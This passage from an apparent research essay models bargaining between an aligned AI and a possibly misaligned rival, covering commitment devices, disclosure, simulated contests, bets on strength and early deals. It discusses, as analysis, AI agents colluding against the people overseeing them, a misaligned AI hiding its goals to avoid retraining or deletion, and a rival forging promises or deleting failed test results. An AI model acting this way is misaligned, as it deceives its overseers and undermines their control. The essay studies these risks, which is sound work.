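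Clifton argues that AIs able to disclose conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium available, and so would fail to disclose only if conditional disclosure were infeasible. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because two AIs that can disclose conditionally could still settle on a worse equilibrium. Clifton recognises this possibility elsewhere in the essay but considers it unlikely.

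A more serious difficulty is that many peaceful agreements are possible. A and a strong M both do better than fighting if M's share is between 0.5 and 0.7, but M prefers the top of that range and A prefers the bottom. Suppose M can demand 0.55, which A's device is sure to accept, or try for 0.65. The higher demand is worth the risk if M thinks A's device has more than a one-third chance of accepting it. A faces a similar choice between conceding 0.55, which it is sure M will accept, and insisting that M take 0.5. Insisting is worth the risk if A is more than 75 percent sure that M's device will give way. If both take the risk, their devices clash and they fight, even though each could have verified everything about the other's strength.

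Clifton calls these incompatible commitments. Better disclosure does not prevent them, because each side has to choose its demand without knowing what the other has committed to. One remedy is a second layer of commitments, under which the commitment devices switch to another bargaining procedure if their first demands clash. That procedure needs careful design, because splitting the difference, for example, gives both sides a reason to start with more extreme demands.

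The two sides may also fail to recognise each other's devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that AIs trained independently might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. A's developers could not rely on help from M's developers, who may have lost control of M, but could publish a design for a device in advance and leave M to adopt it.

### What the people behind A can check

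The people in charge of A would not see what happened in the box. They would receive a share, such as 0.55, and would have to trust A's copy when it said the share was right. They might also worry that the two AIs had colluded against them.

Duclaux and colleagues raise this concern about AI agents in general. In their model of partial transparency, each program receives limited information about the other instead of its full code. They ran experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. When AI agents are supposed to check one another, such cooperation may amount to collusion, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest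 controlling how much agents can learn about each other. That would be difficult in a merger, because A's AI needs to see M's program to verify its promises.

A's overseers could at least limit the damage in advance. Stephenson and colleagues find that when AI agents make mistakes, a cap on what the buyer's agent may pay and a minimum for what the seller's agent may accept preserve most of the gains from trade. A's overseers might similarly forbid any share for M above 0.6. A would then keep at least 0.4, more than the 0.3 it expects from fighting a strong M. The cap would not block every mistaken award. If the box mistook a weak M for a strong one and awarded it 0.55, A would keep 0.45, less than the 0.6 it could have expected from a fight.

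### Early and partial versions

Clifton points out that early AIs may lack the time as well as the skill to make such an agreement. A side that spends long enough designing a more transparent successor could fall dangerously behind its rival. Suppose a strong M's conflict payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 if it tried to set up a binding agreement and failed. Since success would bring it only 0.55, M would try only if it thought success was more than two-thirds likely.

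Clifton also warns that small improvements in commitment or disclosure could make conflict worse, even if perfect versions would prevent it. For example, AIs that could make more credible commitments might commit to carrying out threats more often, and the resulting losses could outweigh the benefits. Clifton says that some internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, supports this warning.

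Better disclosure can have the same effect in the numerical example. Suppose q is 0.65. If M cannot disclose its strength, A makes the safe offer of 0.5 and nobody fights. Now suppose some strong Ms can disclose under a binding agreement and receive 0.55. An M that discloses nothing is then more likely to be weak, so A may offer it only 0.2.

| Proportion of strong Ms able to disclose | A's belief that a silent M is strong | Probability of a fight | A's average payoff |
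|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0% | 0.500 |
| 30% | 57% | 45.5% | 0.504 |
| 50% | 48% | 32.5% | 0.524 |
| 90% | 16% | 6.5% | 0.563 |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0.573 |

When 30 percent of strong Ms can disclose, the probability of a fight rises from zero to 45.5 percent. A still gains slightly on average, so it would offer the agreement anyway. Every fight involves a strong M that cannot disclose, and the risk disappears only when all strong Ms can.

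## Tests of strength, later evidence and early agreements

Even under a binding agreement, disclosure helps only an M that can prove its strength. If some strong Ms can't prove theirs, A and M might still avoid a fight by holding a contest and accepting the result, by making M's share depend on later evidence, or by agreeing before either knows who will be stronger.

### What fighting reveals

The sociologist Georg Simmel observed in 1904 that knowing each other's exact strength would do most to keep two parties from fighting, but that they can often learn this only by fighting. Sanchez-Pages describes in *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information* how later theorists built this idea into models of war. Wagner argued in *Bargaining and War* (2000) that fighting is part of bargaining, not an alternative to it, because nearly all wars end by agreement. Powell modelled war in *Bargaining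 and Learning While Fighting* (2004) as a process in which states risk collapse while they learn about each other.

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, points out that states can manipulate their offers and refusals but not the results of battles. A weak M can refuse an offer just as a strong M would, but it can't win battles as often.

To see how much A would learn from one battle, suppose the two sides fight a small trial battle that M is as likely to win as a full war. A then updates its belief about M's type and makes a final offer. As before, A makes the safe offer only if it is at least 60 percent sure that M is strong.

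| A's belief that M is strong | After M wins the trial | After M loses the trial | Chance of war without a trial | Chance of war with a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 67% | 36% | 50% | 20% |
| 65% | 79% | 51% | 0% | 26% |

In the middle row, a strong M that wins the trial gets the safe offer, so fewer wars follow. In the last row, A would have made the safe offer without the trial, but winning the trial encourages it to gamble. A still gains on average, from 0.50 to 0.52, so it would want the trial if the battle itself destroyed little. Sanchez-Pages finds the same two effects in a model with two rounds of bargaining, where a limited battle can prevent a full war or cause fighting between sides that would otherwise have settled at once.

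One battle is weak evidence of M's strength. If A starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that M is strong, M has to win three battles in a row before A makes the safe offer, and a strong M does that only 22 percent of the time.

More frequent talks don't necessarily speed up agreement. Suppose A and M could exchange offers every hour, and A planned to start low and raise its offer if M refused. A weak M would refuse too and wait an hour for the better offer, so A couldn't learn from a refusal that M was strong. A weak M will take the low offer only if holding out means a long and dangerous fight.

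Baliga and Sjöström (2024) prove in *Long Wars* that this makes some fighting unavoidable under any bargaining procedure when a strong M's conflict payoff and A's average conflict payoff add up to more than the whole stake. They call this the lemons condition, after the used-car market in which buyers who fear a bad car won't pay enough to get a good one. In the numerical example, the condition holds when q is below 1/3, the same threshold below which no procedure can guarantee a deal.

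Their formulas also give a minimum length for the war. Each side collapses at a constant rate, and the war ends when one collapses or they agree. Suppose the yearly collapse rates are 7.5 percent for a strong M, 45 percent for a weak M and 12.5 percent for A. Both sides discount the future at 5 percent a year, and the disputed resource yields almost nothing during the war. Fighting to the end is worth 0.5 to a strong M and 0.2 to a weak one, as in the numerical example, though A does somewhat better against a weak M than before. If q is 0.2, A and a strong M must start fighting at least 57 percent of the time, and their conflict must last nearly five months on average.

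AIs might fight much faster than states, but if every rate in this model, including the discount rate, were 100 times as high, the war would be shorter and no less likely. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, also find that wars over hidden military strength can be long even when the sides can make frequent offers.

### Replacing the war with a contest

In the 2017 online discussion of AI mergers, the participant who expected AIs to merge at once suggested a less destructive way for two AIs on the brink of war to learn who would win. They could fight in 1 percent of the universe, or simulate the war, and bind themselves to accept the result. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* similarly describes two parties replacing a war over territory with a lottery that has the same odds. The parties must agree on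 those odds before holding a lottery, but a contest can produce them without prior agreement.

Suppose A and M have a simulation of the war that reproduces the true odds. They run it many times and give M a share equal to the fraction of wars it wins. A weak M gets 0.3 and a strong M gets 0.6, in each case 0.1 more than it would get by fighting. A also gets 0.1 more in both cases. This works for any value of q, and even if the two sides honestly disagree about p. The impossibility results don't apply, because M's share depends on how it performs and not on what it says.

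The simulation can be slightly inaccurate. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, so M will accept a simulation that understates its chance of winning by less than 0.1, and A will accept one that overstates M's chance by less than 0.1. If each side would lose only 0.01, the simulation has to be accurate to within 0.01. Other ways of reaching a deal also work worst when the sides would lose so little by fighting.

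If the contest settles the whole stake, M has no later war to save its best secret weapon for. If the result only informs further talks, M has good reason to hold the weapon back, because A could study it and prepare a defence. A strong M that held back would then look weak in the contest.

Even if the result is binding, M has to trust A to honour it. Suppose a strong M's advantage is a flaw in A's defences that A can repair once M has used it. M gets 0.6 if A keeps its word. If A repairs the flaw and breaks its word, M gets a weak M's conflict payoff of 0.2. M should take part only if it thinks A is at least 75 percent likely to honour the result.

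A war in 1 percent of the universe would have other problems. Both sides would know when and where it would start, so an M that relied on surprise would do worse than in a real war. China's hidden army in Korea would have helped little in a battle announced in advance. Each side could also send far more than 1 percent of its forces, unless they agreed on limits and could check that they were kept. Some weapons, such as software that spreads by itself, wouldn't stay inside the boundary.

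A simulation avoids these dangers, but it can include M's secrets only if M supplies them. Like the sealed box, it would work best for secret methods of attack, which M could try on a copy of A's defences. A couldn't remove the flaw that M's attack exploits from the copy without knowing where it was, although it could submit defences that were better than its real ones. Hidden hardware is again harder to verify, because M could enter 10,000 chips that it doesn't have and the simulation would treat them as real.

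### Whether the sides could agree on a test

Tests are also open to the objection that a lack of information might stop the sides from agreeing to exchange it. The participant who raised this objection proposed checking it with a simple game in which one side privately knows its type and the two sides can agree, before they bargain, on a procedure that reveals it. The numerical example can serve as that game.

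If the only alternative is a fight, both types of M accept an accurate test, so A learns nothing from M's consent. A weak M might prefer to skip the test if A would otherwise make the safe offer of 0.5. But a strong M expects 0.6 from the test and has no reason to refuse it. A can therefore treat refusal as a sign of weakness and offer only 0.2, less than the 0.3 a weak M would get from the test.

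A is more likely to object to the test. When q is 0.2, A expects 0.70 if it can make a final offer, but only 0.64 from the test, because a weak M would no longer settle for 0.2. M could persuade A to agree to the test by giving it part of the stake. If M gives up 0.09, A expects 0.73, and both types of M still get 0.01 more than they would from fighting. With this transfer, A prefers the test to its own best offer whenever q is between 0.05 and about 0.97.

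The objection therefore fails against an accurate test with a binding result. It is more persuasive against the tests A and M could hold in practice, because they would first have to negotiate the rules. If M insisted that a simulation include attacks on power grids, A might guess that M had such an attack ready and start protecting the grid. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon considers parties that can't commit to leaving their offers unchanged. Accepting a proposal can then harm a party by suggesting that it would have settled for less. M would face the same risk if A could change the rules after M had agreed to them.

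An inaccurate test also lets weak Ms bluff again. Suppose a strong M would win 60 percent of real wars but only 40 percent of simulated ones, because its strength lies in surprise. It expects 0.4 from the test and 0.5 from fighting, so it refuses the test. A then can't be sure that a refusal means weakness, so weak Ms can refuse too. A and M could reduce the leak of information by adopting rules that someone else wrote before the dispute began, but the test would still have to measure the kind of strength M has.

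### Bets on who is stronger

Now suppose that A and M have seen the same evidence and M isn't hiding anything, but M puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and A puts it at 0.3. M wants a share of at least 0.5, and A will concede at most 0.4. They can still merge if they let M's share depend on something they will observe later.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked how a machine should act on behalf of two players with different beliefs. Critch looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one player without being worse for the other. Applied to A and M, the result is that the successor must at each step maximise

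(1 − w) × P_A × E_A + w × P_M × E_M

M's initial weight is w. P_A is the probability that A's beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed so far, and E_A is the utility A would expect under its own beliefs. P_M and E_M are the same quantities for M. Every observation therefore shifts priority towards the side that thought it more likely. If both sides have the same beliefs, P_A and P_M are always equal, and the formula reduces to the fixed weights that Dai proposed.

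In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27. An equal split would give them only 20 each, and any robot that puts fixed weights on their interests does worse than the bet for at least one of them.

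A and M could make a similar bet on strength. Suppose the successor will run one simulated battle after the merger, and each side's estimate of p is also its estimate of M's chance of winning it.

| Agreement | M's share if it wins the battle | M's share if it loses | What M expects to get | What A expects to get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moderate bet | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
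| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| No merger, so they fight | | | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A would rather fight than accept the equal split, but both sides prefer either bet to fighting. With equal starting weights, Critch's rule produces the all-or-nothing bet if utility rises in proportion to the share. If utility grows with the logarithm of the share, the rule produces a less extreme split, and evidence from several battles adds up. M's share starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.87 if M wins six battles out of ten or falls to 0.14 if it wins three.

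Critch's rule doesn't work as intended if M has private information. Suppose M knows that it is weak and expects to win the battle with probability 0.3. A doesn't know M's type and, with q at 0.5, puts M's chance of winning at 0.45. M therefore gives its own defeat a probability of 0.7, while A gives it only 0.55. If M loses, its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.56 because it predicted the result better than A did.

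The result excludes this case by assuming that each player knows the other's beliefs and sees no reason to change its own. If A knew that M expected to lose, A would revise its estimate. Critch acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic when one player has seen things the other hasn't, and suggests that a player might give up some weight in return for information. Critch also notes that players may exaggerate what they could get without a deal, and leaves both problems to later work.

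A bet with fixed terms is safer for A. If a weak M accepts the moderate bet in the table, it expects 0.38 and A expects 0.62, which is still more than A would get from fighting. But A shouldn't let M choose the subject of the bet, since M could pick a question it already knew the answer to.

The sides could also merge first and let the successor set the weights. The successor would have both sides' records, including M's secret methods and the true state of A's defences, and no rival would remain to exploit them. Some bluffs would fail during the handover. For example, if M had claimed 10,000 chips, it would have to deliver them. M could still forge a promise from an ally or delete the results of tests it had failed.

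Before the successor had goals of its own, A and M would have to specify how it should estimate p, and prevent it from pursuing either side's goals until it had finished. If it could choose the weights in the sum it was maximising, it would favour whichever side's goals were easier to satisfy. Nobody could check the estimate against the real outcome, because the war would never happen. If A and M disagreed about how to interpret evidence, they would have to agree in advance on what evidence the successor should count, such as simulated battles or the hardware each side handed over.

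### Agreeing before anyone knows who is strong

Hidden strength can't prevent a deal if the sides make it before either learns its own strength. In the earlier example, where each side's strength is a number between 0 and 1 that only it knows, the strongest type of each side demands a share of 0.6, and no procedure can guarantee a merger. Before they learn those numbers, both sides put M's chance of winning at 0.5 and each expects 0.4 from a fight, so both would accept any share for M between 0.4 and 0.6.

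An early deal is hard to keep. Suppose that only M's strength is uncertain, that q is 0.2, and that M doesn't yet know its type either. Both sides estimate p at 0.36 and could agree on that share. If M then discovers that it is strong, it expects 0.5 from fighting, which is 0.14 more than its agreed share. The deal survives only if M would lose more than 0.14 by breaking it, or if M has already handed over its resources.

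*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines early agreements among states and individuals. In its main example, the United States and China expect one of them to use AI to gain a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each country values every tenfold increase equally. An even chance of winning is then worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000 to the gamble.

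| Chance that the United States wins | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

The gain from an agreement is what remains after each country has received just enough to give up its chance of winning everything. Forethought shows that this gain shrinks on average as the countries learn who is likely to win, even if one is already ahead. The leading country may want to hold out for better terms, but the other can offer it a larger share to settle early.

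This argument for haste depends on aversion to risk, and both countries know the odds throughout. In the numerical example, where neither side is averse to risk, a merger saves 0.2 whatever the value of p. If both sides learned that M was strong, they would agree on a larger share for it. Waiting harms A and M when one of them learns something that the other doesn't.

Forethought argues that voluntary early deals improve everyone's prospects by their own judgment, and that sharing power would leave room for more than one set of values. Its main worry is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. For example, when the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s, most people quickly sold them for very little. Enforcement is also uncertain, because states have no higher authority to appeal to, and a country that could seize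 everything by breaking the deal would have little to fear from sanctions. Possible remedies include growing at similar rates so that neither country gets far ahead, AI systems that punish violations automatically, and a jointly built enforcement body. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work. It considers power-sharing between major powers the most promising kind of early deal but the hardest to achieve.

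Some of the safeguards it suggests for early deals would weaken a merger agreement. One is to cancel deals that turn out to have been badly judged at the time. A strong M would have an incentive to claim that its deal was one of these. Another is to limit how much of its future resources anyone can commit. If A and M could commit only 10 percent, they would still have to bargain over the other 90 percent after M had learned its strength. An expiry date would also force them to bargain again, and Forethought warns that it could start a race for the strongest position before the next talks.

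The parties to Forethought's deals already exist and can speak for themselves, but a misaligned AI might not exist yet, or might be hiding its goals from people who could retrain or delete it. A could promise a share to any misaligned system that came forward later, but the promise would bind only A. If A promised 0.36, a weak M would accept, and a strong M would refuse and fight. With q at 0.2, A would average 0.57, compared with 0.70 if it had promised nothing and later offered 0.2.

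An early misaligned AI that did come forward might be easy to satisfy. If people had a 99 percent chance of keeping control and both sides valued resources as in Forethought's example, people would concede up to about 9 percent of them, and the AI would accept as little as 0.01 percent. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would want about 1 percent, still within that range. People could also examine the AI more easily at this stage than later, because they would still control the computers it ran on.

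But the AI would have to make a promise on behalf of its successors, because further training might change its goals or other systems might replace it. A successor with different goals would be a new M with its own hidden strength, and it would have no reason of its own to keep the earlier system's promise.
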